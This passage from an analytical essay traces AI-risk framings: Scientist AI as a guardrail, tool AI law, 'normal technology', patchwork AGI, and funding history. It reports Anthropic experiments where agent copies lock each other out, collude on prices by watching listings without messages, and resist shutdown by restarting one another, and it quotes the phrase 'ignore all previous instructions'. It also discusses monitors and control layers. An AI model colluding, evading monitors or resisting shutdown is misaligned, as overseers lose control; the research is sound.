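Bengio and colleagues' technical defence is to have the system check its own answers. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer. Typing "ignore all previous instructions" should not help, because the system would treat those words as text that somebody wrote rather than as a command. But this defence works only on copies whose owners leave it switched on. Bengio and colleagues rely on security, legislation and international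 treaties to stop owners who want a dangerous agent.

Their better reply to the objection that competition will favour agents anyway is that companies can keep their agents and use Scientist AI to check them. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the chance of harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. Anthropic's programming agent already works under a classifier that does something similar, so companies would be improving a component they use rather than giving up a product. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI in this way, as one layer of protection alongside independent checks and operational controls.

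Bengio and colleagues say the checker would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. In the short term, they would adapt an existing language model for the job. In the long term, somebody would have to train a second frontier system by largely untried methods and keep pace with companies that can put all their resources into agents.

The guardrail also changes the purpose of the proposal. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues presented non-agentic AI as an alternative to the industry's path. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* described building agentic systems on top of the predictor as a direction of its current research, and noted that the new safety case did not cover those systems. The project now looks more like an attempt to build agents around an honest predictor than an attempt to do without agents.

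### LawZero's backers

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with 15 staff and about $30 million, which he expected to last around 18 months. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) lists Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn among the donors. Tallinn had doubted Karnofsky's forecast of tool-like general AI, but people may fund a safer design because they don't expect it to arrive by default.

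The Gates Foundation added a grant that August. By then, researchers had caught real models deceiving people and resisting shutdown in tests, which gave Bengio's argument an advantage that Karnofsky's never had. In January 2026, Bengio said his research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*).

Governments then became the largest backers. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. Safety was only part of the appeal. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) had named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, alongside plans to depend less on foreign technology. A Canadian laboratory led by a Turing Award winner suited those plans well, regardless of ministers'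 views on consequence-invariance. The money should at least let LawZero try its methods on a larger scale.

### Building tools by law

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, physicists who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argue for tools mainly as a matter of policy. In his essay "Keep the Future Human" (2025), Aguirre took AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence" and thought the danger lay in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A protein-folding program, for example, excels at one task but does nothing on its own, and a self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. Aguirre argued that systems lacking at least one of the three properties could provide most of the benefits people wanted from AI.

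Tegmark uses "tool" more loosely than Karnofsky, whose definition excludes driverless cars. Tegmark has counted a self-driving car as a tool if its makers can give very strong guarantees that people will stay in control. His definition is easier to defend commercially because it permits many of the agents that companies want to sell, but it is hard to say what counts as a guarantee.

Aguirre did not expect companies to hold back voluntarily. He proposed legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if no one proves negligence. The strictest liability would apply to systems that combined all three properties, giving companies a financial reason to leave one out.

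Autonomy is hard to regulate because a customer can add it after the sale with a few lines of code. Even Byrnes's rule that general AI may only put pixels on a screen has this weakness, because a program can read the screen and click the buttons for the AI. Computing power is much easier to measure, but a cap on it restricts a very large Scientist AI as much as a very large agent.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, has a similar drawback. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Its central prohibition depends on how capable a system is, not whether it acts on its own, so it might also outlaw a superhuman predictor with no goals. Someone who accepts Bengio's argument would want the law to distinguish such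 predictors from agents, but anyone who doubts that agency can be kept out of a superhuman predictor would see no reason to make an exception.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They expected AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. But they called it "normal" because they thought its effects would arrive at the pace of change in people and institutions, and that people would have time to respond.

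In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan (2026) described a four-stage process in which models improve, companies turn them into products, some people adopt the products, and finally whole industries reorganise. The last stage takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners first swapped their steam engines for electric generators and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that, because electric power could go wherever it was needed, they could lay out the whole factory around an assembly line.

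Narayanan's main example was programming. He estimated that writing and debugging code had been only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, and testing, delivering and answering for the result. By the formula that Gwern used, making that third ten times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.43, and making it instantaneous by 1.5. Narayanan took this as a reason AI had not replaced engineers. Gwern drew the opposite lesson from the same arithmetic, that companies gain by removing the people. The disagreement is over whether AI can decide what to build and answer for the results, and whether customers and courts would accept that.

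Reliability is one obstacle. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can give it only those. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so it would complete ten in a row only about 3% of the time. Standard tests do not distinguish between the two. Narayanan's team measured reliability separately and found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years in which accuracy rose sharply. He concluded that, for the time being, an agent could have only two of three properties: general-purpose, fully automated and used where mistakes are serious. Aguirre wants the law to prevent a similar combination. Narayanan thinks practical difficulties already prevent it, though he hopes reliability will improve.

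In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argued directly against the agent picture. They said that a machine's power depends on what people allow it to do, so companies can limit its permissions, monitor it and keep people responsible, as they do with other hazardous technology. They added that a system that took instructions literally enough to turn the world into paperclips would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one. This is a good reply to the paperclip story, but a weaker one to the worry that a system might behave well until it had enough power to misbehave.

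### What the two sides agreed on

Some of the sharpest replies came from the AI Futures Project, whose scenario "AI 2027" describes AI automating AI research and soon escaping human control. In July 2025, Alexander and others from the project argued that AI was spreading faster than electricity had, because a doctor or programmer could start using a chatbot without waiting for an employer to reorganise. They also doubted that monitoring and permissions could control a system much more intelligent than people for long if its goals were wrong.

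That November, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with Kokotajlo and two of his "AI 2027" co-authors. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in 2027. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

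So the two sides accepted much the same conditional statement but disagreed about how soon its condition might be met. Narayanan repeated the condition in his keynote, saying the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This makes the view easier to defend. It also makes it less useful against the safety community, which has mainly feared such a discontinuity, because years of slow adoption cannot show that one will not happen.

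Narayanan did not think the exception was a large concession. He argued that recursive self-improvement, humanlike ability, economic usefulness and superintelligence are separate achievements, and that none guarantees the others. A system that improved its own code would not automatically cure cancer, because clinical trials would still take 10 to 15 years and often thousands of patients. This is a strong argument about benefits but less reassuring about harm, because an AI could break into computer networks without waiting for clinical trials.

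### Different audiences

Scientist AI has attracted support both inside and outside the safety community. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn were established funders of AI safety, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, gave Bengio a long interview about his plan. They could take it seriously without giving up earlier beliefs, because Bengio and colleagues cite Omohundro and Bostrom on why agents tend to seek power, and offer their design as a way to avoid that problem. Ministers and foundations could support the project for its promised uses in medicine and science.

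Narayanan and Kapoor found their warmest audience outside the AI safety community. Narayanan said he was thrilled by the reception of his keynote to machine-learning researchers anxious about their own jobs. He and Kapoor are now turning their essay into a book. People in the safety community also read the essay closely, but mostly to argue with it. Accepting it would have meant deciding that much of their own work addressed a remote danger.

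Some scholars outside both groups defend tool AI for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) argues against calling AI a competitor or a collaborator, because real agency requires forethought, intention and self-reflection, which machines lack. On this view, the word "agent" overstates what the machine can do and hides the people who design and control it. That may be a good reason to choose words carefully and to hold companies responsible, but it does not address Bengio's worry, because a program can delete the wrong files or resist being switched off without any capacity for self-reflection.

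## Why did ecosystem views return in 2025 and 2026?

Bengio, Aguirre and Narayanan disagreed about how much freedom to give an AI system, but they mostly considered one system at a time. By 2025 developers were also having agents work in groups. That December, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argued that general intelligence might first appear in such a group, before any single model had it. The paper called this possibility "patchwork AGI".

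### General ability without a general system

Tomašev and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system that can do any task people routinely do. No model could do that in 2025. A model might answer a doctoral-level question and then fail at something trivial. But agents had different strengths, because developers had given them different tools, data and "scaffolding" (the software that guides a model through a job). If agents can find one another and pass work along, a group may be able to do jobs that no single member can.

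Their example is a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent A takes the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures, and Agent D, which can run code, works out the trends. Agent A then writes the summary.

Tomašev and colleagues also argue that the best model is too expensive for most jobs. Suppose a frontier model charges $1 to process an insurance claim and never makes a mistake, while a small specialised model charges 5 cents and gets nine claims in ten right. An insurer that tries the small model first, and sends only its failures to the frontier model, pays an average of 15 cents per claim. They expect savings like this to create demand for many cheap specialists and for programs that choose among them. The saving disappears if the insurer needs the frontier model to find the small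 model's mistakes, because it then pays for both models on every claim.

The financial report is a weaker example than it was in 2025. A programming agent can now search the web, read the filings and run the code, so it could do all four jobs itself. Ngo had similarly objected to Drexler that a company might merge services with overlapping abilities. The patchwork hypothesis therefore depends on there being tasks that a group does better than one capable agent with all the tools.

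Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code without talking to one another. With the same model, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of them were in code that the separate agents had not been assigned to search. Within the assigned parts, the two methods were about equally efficient.

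The group developed something like a division of labour. Its members started out identical, then built tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group was finding different flaws, though it was not clearly better at finding them.

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's 2019 report as a precedent and say their own contribution is to work out what such a system would mean for safety. Drexler mostly discussed services that people build and combine on purpose, whereas Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a patchwork that nobody planned. People might not recognise it at first, since there would be no single model to test. It could also arrive suddenly, as in the old agent picture, but without any model improving, if someone released a much better program for dividing work among existing agents.

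They call this scenario "relatively understudied". That seems fair for the unplanned version, although Drexler, Critch and researchers in cooperative AI had written about related questions. Cooperative AI studies how AI systems can work well with one another and with people.

### Four layers of protection

Most safety methods assume one model and one developer. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping those methods and adding protections that cover groups of models, for a total of four layers.

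- **Market design:** rules, prices and limits that shape how agents deal with one another.
- **Safety of each agent:** minimum standards for alignment, resistance to attack and reliable shutdown.
- **Monitoring:** people and software that watch the whole network for new abilities, collusion and concentrations of power.
- **Regulation:** liability, insurance, common standards and international agreements.

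The market layer is the most original. Agents would trade inside a controlled environment with few connections to the outside, and each would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading when activity surged. An agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a fee, because the duplicates make everyone else's searches slower and less accurate.

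An agent would also have to put down a bond before taking on risky work, and would lose it if an overseer caught it cheating. Suppose it gains nothing when caught, and the chance of catching it is q. Cheating stops paying when:

bond > gain from cheating × (1 − q) ÷ q

If an agent could gain $1,000 by cheating and overseers catch one cheat in five, the bond has to exceed $4,000 to deter it. If agents get better at hiding and overseers catch only one in twenty, the bond has to exceed $19,000, which would shut out many honest small firms. The bond therefore works best where monitoring is already good.

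Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. Agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, and every connection that lets them do so could also let them harm it. The researchers want people to approve important actions, but expect that agents could overwhelm the reviewers with too many requests. Claude Code users were already approving nearly every request when each had only one agent to watch. Careful agents will also tend to be slower and more expensive than careless ones, so customers may prefer the careless ones unless the market rewards safety.

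Even so, they think a group of agents might be easier to govern than one very capable model, because people can monitor what agents send each other more easily than they can read a neural network. They also expect the layers to be robust if their failures are largely unrelated. Elsewhere they see an advantage in agents being copies of one model, since copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But if the traders, the judges and the monitors all run on the same model, their failures may be related, and one blind spot could defeat several layers at once, much as it would have defeated Drexler's critic models.

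### How groups of agents go wrong

Earlier in 2025, Lewis Hammond and more than forty co-authors had published "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI". Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, summarises the report's three types of failure as miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The report's threat models don't depend on the forecast that AGI will arrive as a patchwork, because even two fairly limited agents can miscoordinate.

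Miscoordination occurs when agents have compatible goals but still get in each other's way. Hammond and his co-authors demonstrated it with two models trained on the driving conventions of different countries. The training raised the models' rate of coordination failure from 5% of scenarios to 77.5%, although each model's way of driving would have worked among drivers like itself. This suggests that a market of specialized models may not coordinate on its own.

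Copies of an AI model can cause problems by tending to do the same thing at the same time. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a computer system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They each set up programs that asked for a slot about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Conflict arises when agents have incompatible goals. Anthropic's researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs for each model they tested. With every model, the copies quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid one another's work and locked one another out of the system.

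How the conflict ended depended on the model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of these one copy first shut the others out and later relented. The copies that agreed to a truce often cleaned up the damage and asked for a person to decide. Greater capability alone doesn't explain the truces, because Anthropic found that its strongest models could also use force sooner.

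Agents collude when they cooperate at someone else's expense. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a simulated market where they all bought the same product for 10 and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller. If five sellers charge 15 and split 100 customers equally, each makes a profit of 100. A seller who drops the price to 14.99 gets all the customers and makes 499. This incentive to undercut the others should push prices down towards 10.

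The agents mostly avoided undercutting each other. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. This weakens the argument that groups of agents are easy to govern because people can read their messages, since these agents could coordinate without sending any.

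These experiments used Anthropic's models in artificial settings, but real markets would contain agents from several companies. Anthropic expects that variety to make agents behave less alike, though the driving result suggests that it also causes different failures.

The remedies can also work against each other. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) points out that training agents to defer to a team makes harmful teamwork easier. Training them to resist other agents may make them more prone to conflict, and perhaps harder for people to correct.

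### What revived the view?

The central argument predated 2025 and drew on Drexler's work. The biggest change was that people could now use the kinds of systems it described. In 2019 readers had to imagine services that planned, wrote code and delegated work to other services. By late 2025 many programmers had an AI agent on their own computers, and developers were beginning to run several together. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. They produced 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000, and the compiler could build the kernel of the Linux operating system.

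Shared standards made it easier to connect agents. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to link AI systems to tools and data. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different developers exchange work. Linking 100 agents to one another individually would take 4,950 custom connections, but with one standard, each agent only needs to support it once. Tomašev and colleagues thought the spread of these standards might matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

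They connected this to the economics of adoption. As long as agents are expensive to install and supervise, few will join the network and a patchwork remains unlikely. If standards cut that cost to nearly nothing, agents could join faster than anyone builds the protections. This forecast is better specified than Drexler's because people can track the cost of connecting agents.

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts, appeared next. It relied on OpenClaw, software that gives an agent access to everything on its user's computer. By the start of February 2026, the agents' popular posts included cryptocurrency scams, warnings about security holes in OpenClaw, and reflections on how it felt to switch from one underlying model to another. In *Into the mist*, Clark compared the site to a demonstration by the Wright brothers. Earlier experiments had used tens or perhaps hundreds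 of agents, while Moltbook had tens of thousands. Clark asked what would happen once such agents could pay one another or offer people money for jobs.

Moltbook appeared after Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper, so it can't explain why they wrote it, but it probably made the idea easier to picture. Ruan reports more than 770,000 registered agents, but only about 90,700 of them, or roughly one in eight, were active over the first three weeks studied. By Tomašev and colleagues' own test, a crowd of agents is a patchwork AGI only if the group can solve a wide range of problems that no member could solve alone, and agents can talk to each other constantly without meeting that test.

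The subject became more urgent later in 2026 because of several security incidents in which agents worked together in ways their developers had not intended. Anderson noted that Hammond and his co-authors had warned of problems like these the year before.

The paper also carried Google DeepMind's name, which surely helped people notice it, whereas Drexler had developed his model almost alone. But Google had a commercial interest in agents that deal with one another, and so did some of the people who took up the idea. Ruan's paper, which repeats the patchwork argument at length, comes from a foundation promoting its own blockchain as the legal and social infrastructure for agents. The foundation's use of the argument is uptake of a kind, but it is little evidence of whether the forecast is right.

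The ecosystem view was also easy for safety researchers to accept, because Tomašev and colleagues, like Kulveit and his co-authors, wanted the new work done in addition to work on individual models.

### Copies with a director

In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by a team of dozens of AI agents. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, and the agents rewrote the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. They finished in 11 days and proved about 29,500 smaller theorems along the way.

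They were copies of one general-purpose model. According to Anthropic, the only mathematical direction people gave them was occasional high-level instructions from the researcher Tianyi Peng, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote none of the mathematics except a one-line statement of the goal.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University designed. It kept a shared map of which statements depended on which others, so an agent could see what still needed a proof. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent objected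 to a lemma that another had approved. The second agent rechecked its reasoning and found it had been wrong.

In October the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says the company's engineers and mathematicians directed "swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days. People seem to have been more involved than in the Fermat project. They gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, credit 31 human contributors. It is less clear whether the agents all ran on the same model.

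Anthropic then tried the Fermat proof again, without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 copies of the model, with one lead and 999 helpers. The lead divided up the work, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first project, and their proof was a seventh as long. Anthropic gave them a head start by supplying 60 statements to aim for and 47 results from the first project.

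| Project | Agents | Model | Director | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens | Copies of one Anthropic model | A researcher, occasionally | 11 days |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens | Unclear | Axiom's engineers and mathematicians | 24 days |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 | Copies of an early Claude Fable 5.2 | One of the copies | 28.7 hours |

Like Drexler's services, each agent in the Fermat teams took on a bounded task and returned a result that others could use. But the teams were not a market, because nobody chose an agent for being cheaper or better trained for a particular job, and the same advanced model handled both the easy lemmas and the hard ones. This is only weak evidence against the economic argument for specialists, because a company testing its own model does not compare suppliers as an insurer with claims to process would.

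Tomašev and colleagues expected people in an agent economy mainly to organise and check the work. In the second Fermat run, a copy of the model organised the work and Lean did the essential checking. Delegating was unusually safe here because Lean rejects bad proofs, whereas bad market research from a helper may mislead everyone who uses it.

The market layer of their framework would also have done little here, because a bond or fee has no effect when one company owns every agent and would be paying itself. Anthropic relied on the kinds of protection in the second and third layers. It kept each agent in a separate environment without internet access, had a classifier check every command and file edit before it ran, and had another monitor review the team's actions.

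### One agent or many?

Someone who holds the agent picture can reply that a thousand copies pursuing one goal are a single agent. Kokotajlo argued in 2023 that copies of a model had little reason to conflict with one another, while Barnett pointed out that nobody had seen large groups of copies coordinate, though people now have.

Tomašev and colleagues partly agree with this reply. They say agents can form a "group agent", as people do when they set up a corporation, and that the group may have aims its members lack. Anderson also suggests that one could treat a swarm as an agent itself and ask whether it is less aligned than its members. He cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model alone.

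Whether a team of AIs is treated as one agent or many affects what developers should test. If the team is one agent, its goal is the main danger, and developers need to examine the team as a whole. If it is many agents, the rules for sharing work and settling disputes matter more.

The turf war over programming languages shows that copies don't always act as one. They fought because their instructions differed in the name of a language. A shared goal and a shared record of the work united the Fermat teams, and an operator can take either away. Yet the 98% truce rate with Mythos 5 suggests that copies of newer models may resume cooperating much more easily.

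A unified agent should also use everything its parts know. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held facts of its own that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups running on the other models in only 17% to 36%.

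The first Fermat proof shows signs of the same problem. About two in five of the theorem statements in its files also appear word for word in another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. A single mathematician would probably have proved it once and reused it. The platform caused some of this duplication by having agents prove each piece separately, so the duplication is weaker evidence than the voting experiment. The second proof is shorter, possibly because the larger team shared its work better, but it also used a different model and different tools.

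Shared mistakes would instead suggest one mind running in many places. When Anthropic started 30 copies on a joint project at the same moment, 18 of them picked the same name for their branch of the code. The Fermat agents, however, caught one another's errors, which they could not have done if they had all made the same ones. Errors were easier to catch in their work because a mathematical claim has a definite answer, which an agent can work out again.

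A more direct experiment would replace the lead halfway through a run, or have it give an order that contradicts the original task. If the helpers kept working towards the original goal, the goal would belong to the team. If they followed the new order, the team would look more like a tool of whoever led it, and controlling the lead would be most of the safety problem.

Shutdown would be another good test. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction can resist it as a group. For example, suppose two agents both stop when told to, but each is also assigned to restart the other if it stops. If an operator shuts down either one, the other will restart it. Each agent would pass a shutdown test on its own, but the pair would keep running, like the single machine in the old stories.

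## How much did funders, institutions and forums decide?

Backing from funders, institutions and forums clearly helped some framings spread, but it was not the only factor. An idea has an advantage when an organisation pays people to develop it and newcomers read it before anything else, even if its argument is no stronger than others. Patchwork AGI, for example, reached its readers with Google DeepMind's name attached, while Drexler had developed a similar idea almost alone. But the framings with the most support were not always the ones that caught on, and the agent picture spread before most of the money arrived.

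### What social researchers found

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people worried about AI risk have formed an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They look at four of its activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imagined computer science student who gets reading, a career plan and research questions all from this one community. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and decides to work on AI risk, then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings.

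This explains how such a community could keep itself going. It doesn't show that its members are mistaken, or that they would have chosen a different framing with different funders. Physicists also teach one another's students, review one another's grants and award one another prizes.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers selected from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. The papers were on AI safety or on AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms such as biased decisions. About 83% of the links between authors stayed inside one field, compared with about half if the authors who kept to a single field had paired up at random. However, 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the two groups are less separate than the 83% figure suggests.

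Safety researchers rarely wrote with people who study how technology affects society, which may help explain why framings about institutions arrived late. But this explanation is only a guess, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by field, not by framing.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) studied the framings more directly in *AI going rogue?*. At least two of them read each of 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI. Most of the articles treated AI as a stand-alone, autonomous agent, and almost none discussed the companies, investment, computer chips or politics that AI depends on. So the agent framing still dominated academic journal articles on the subject in 2024.

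Their method made that result more likely, though. In September 2024, a few months before *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, they searched for phrases such as "rogue AI" and "existential risk". They also left out technical reports and forum posts, where Drexler, Christiano and Critch had published.

### Where the money came from

The agent picture developed with very little money. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years. Its main funders gave it a little over £4 million between 2005 and 2016, about 60% of which came from an Oxford school funded by the writer James Martin. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015.

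Sandberg writes that the institute's funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Karnofsky helped build, gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. By then the book had been a bestseller for years, so these grants can't explain why it spread.

The early money may have mattered more, because there was so little of it. Sandberg points out that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and that the institute began with none of these. Without Martin's money, Bostrom and his colleagues might have had to work on something else.

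In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. MIRI submitted five of its best recent results on "Agent Foundations", a mathematical research programme on designing highly reliable agents. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the work, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme. The advisers thought a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce about as much as all five results in one to three years. They also agreed that the programme was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

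Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant but still gave $500,000, which MIRI (2016) called its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own judgment and wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how standard methods could go wrong. It then gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, and about $2.65 million over two, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

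Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, repeatedly paid for MIRI's research despite strong doubts about the methods, so it did not support only what it already believed. However, both organisations thought that a powerful AI with the wrong goals was a serious danger, and Open Philanthropy listed MIRI's early work on that problem among its reasons for giving. The grant broadened the range of research within the agent picture but did little for rival pictures.

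Open Philanthropy's largest early AI safety grant was $30 million to OpenAI. In an interview quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs …*, Karnofsky said the grant was partly meant to secure a board seat for a few years. A critical blog post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The post argued that $30 million meant little to OpenAI and that the two organisations were really exchanging approval. If so, OpenAI would probably have built its language models without the grant, and those models changed the debate about framings more than any grant to a philosopher did.

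The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the total from the funders it lists. The bulletin's figures are often best guesses from public information. Coefficient Giving may give $1 billion in 2026, but its share would fall to about 56% because other funders are expanding faster. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects, is closing after giving just under $35 million since 2017, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. That total is close to Coefficient Giving's estimated average monthly giving to AI safety in 2025.

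AI companies have become important backers too. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its existing computing power to a new safety team. One forum critic thought this was too little because the company's computing power was growing about 4.2-fold a year, so a fifth of the 2023 total would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 total. OpenAI broke up the team within a year. But company researchers have continued to produce much of the evidence about agents, because they have the newest models and can run hundreds of copies at once. For example, a university would have struggled to afford Anthropic's experiments on groups of agents.

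### Three framings from one institute

The Future of Humanity Institute provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* there, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the main paper on oracles, and Drexler wrote his report on AI services. All three works came from Oxford and had largely the same donors. The institute's prestige therefore can't explain why the book made the picture of advanced AI as an agent famous, while the paper led to a small specialism and people discussed the report widely but hardly developed its ideas.

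But support within the institute was uneven. *Superintelligence* began as a chapter of a book on existential risk that Bostrom started in 2009. As the chapter grew, a study group discussed drafts and wrote related papers, and Bostrom's colleagues circulated an early manuscript at a conference in 2011. Drexler had no comparable support for his report. A year after it came out, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising money or hiring, and much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. The faculty later declined to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

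The hiring freeze may have kept Drexler from building a team, but it can't fully explain why he didn't have one. He had been sharing drafts since 2016. At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, and its researchers were free to start their own groups. Allan Dafoe's programme on AI governance began in 2017, became the largest team and left in 2021 to escape the university's bureaucracy. Sandberg's history nonetheless describes the services model as Drexler's work alone.

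The other framings don't follow a simple pattern either.

| Framing | Main early support | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picture | MIRI's donors and the Future of Humanity Institute | Became standard while budgets were small |
| Oracle AI | Future of Humanity Institute | A small specialism that relied on Armstrong |
| Tool AI | None of its own | Lost ground as a forecast, then returned as a design |
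| AI services model | Future of Humanity Institute | Much discussed, little developed |
| Christiano's two stories | OpenAI employed him, but no known grant | Became standard scenarios |
| Gradual disempowerment | A university group in Prague, with co-authors elsewhere | A growing research topic |
| Scientist AI | Philanthropists, then two governments | Mostly theory so far |
| Patchwork AGI | Google DeepMind | Too recent to judge |

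Christiano wrote his short post without a team, whereas Drexler had an office, a salary and at least two years to write. If support were decisive, Drexler's framing should have done better.

### The funder who gave up his own idea

Tool AI seems even harder to explain if funding decides which framings gain traction. Karnofsky proposed it, later ran the field's largest funder, and could have paid dozens of people to develop it.

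Holden Karnofsky had largely dropped the tool AI idea by early 2015, before Open Philanthropy made its main grants in this area. The framing was therefore never well funded, and nobody knows what $10 million would have done for it in 2013. Researchers might have worked out how to make a planning program show its reasoning, or found that it was impossible.

MIRI helped persuade its future funder to take up AI risk. Open Philanthropy says that informal conversations with MIRI over several years contributed to its decision to investigate the subject and eventually to fund work on it. Karnofsky's own reasons were mostly about what experts thought and where AI was heading, and he gave them before he had many grantees he might have wanted to please.

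### What backing does explain

Funding has a much clearer effect on who gets hired. The Future of Humanity Institute used its larger budget to start a scheme in 2018 that let young researchers work there for two years, and it also paid for doctoral students. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of people doing technical safety research grows by 21% a year, which would double it in less than four years. Apart from a miscellaneous group, the largest categories are the safety of language models and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network.

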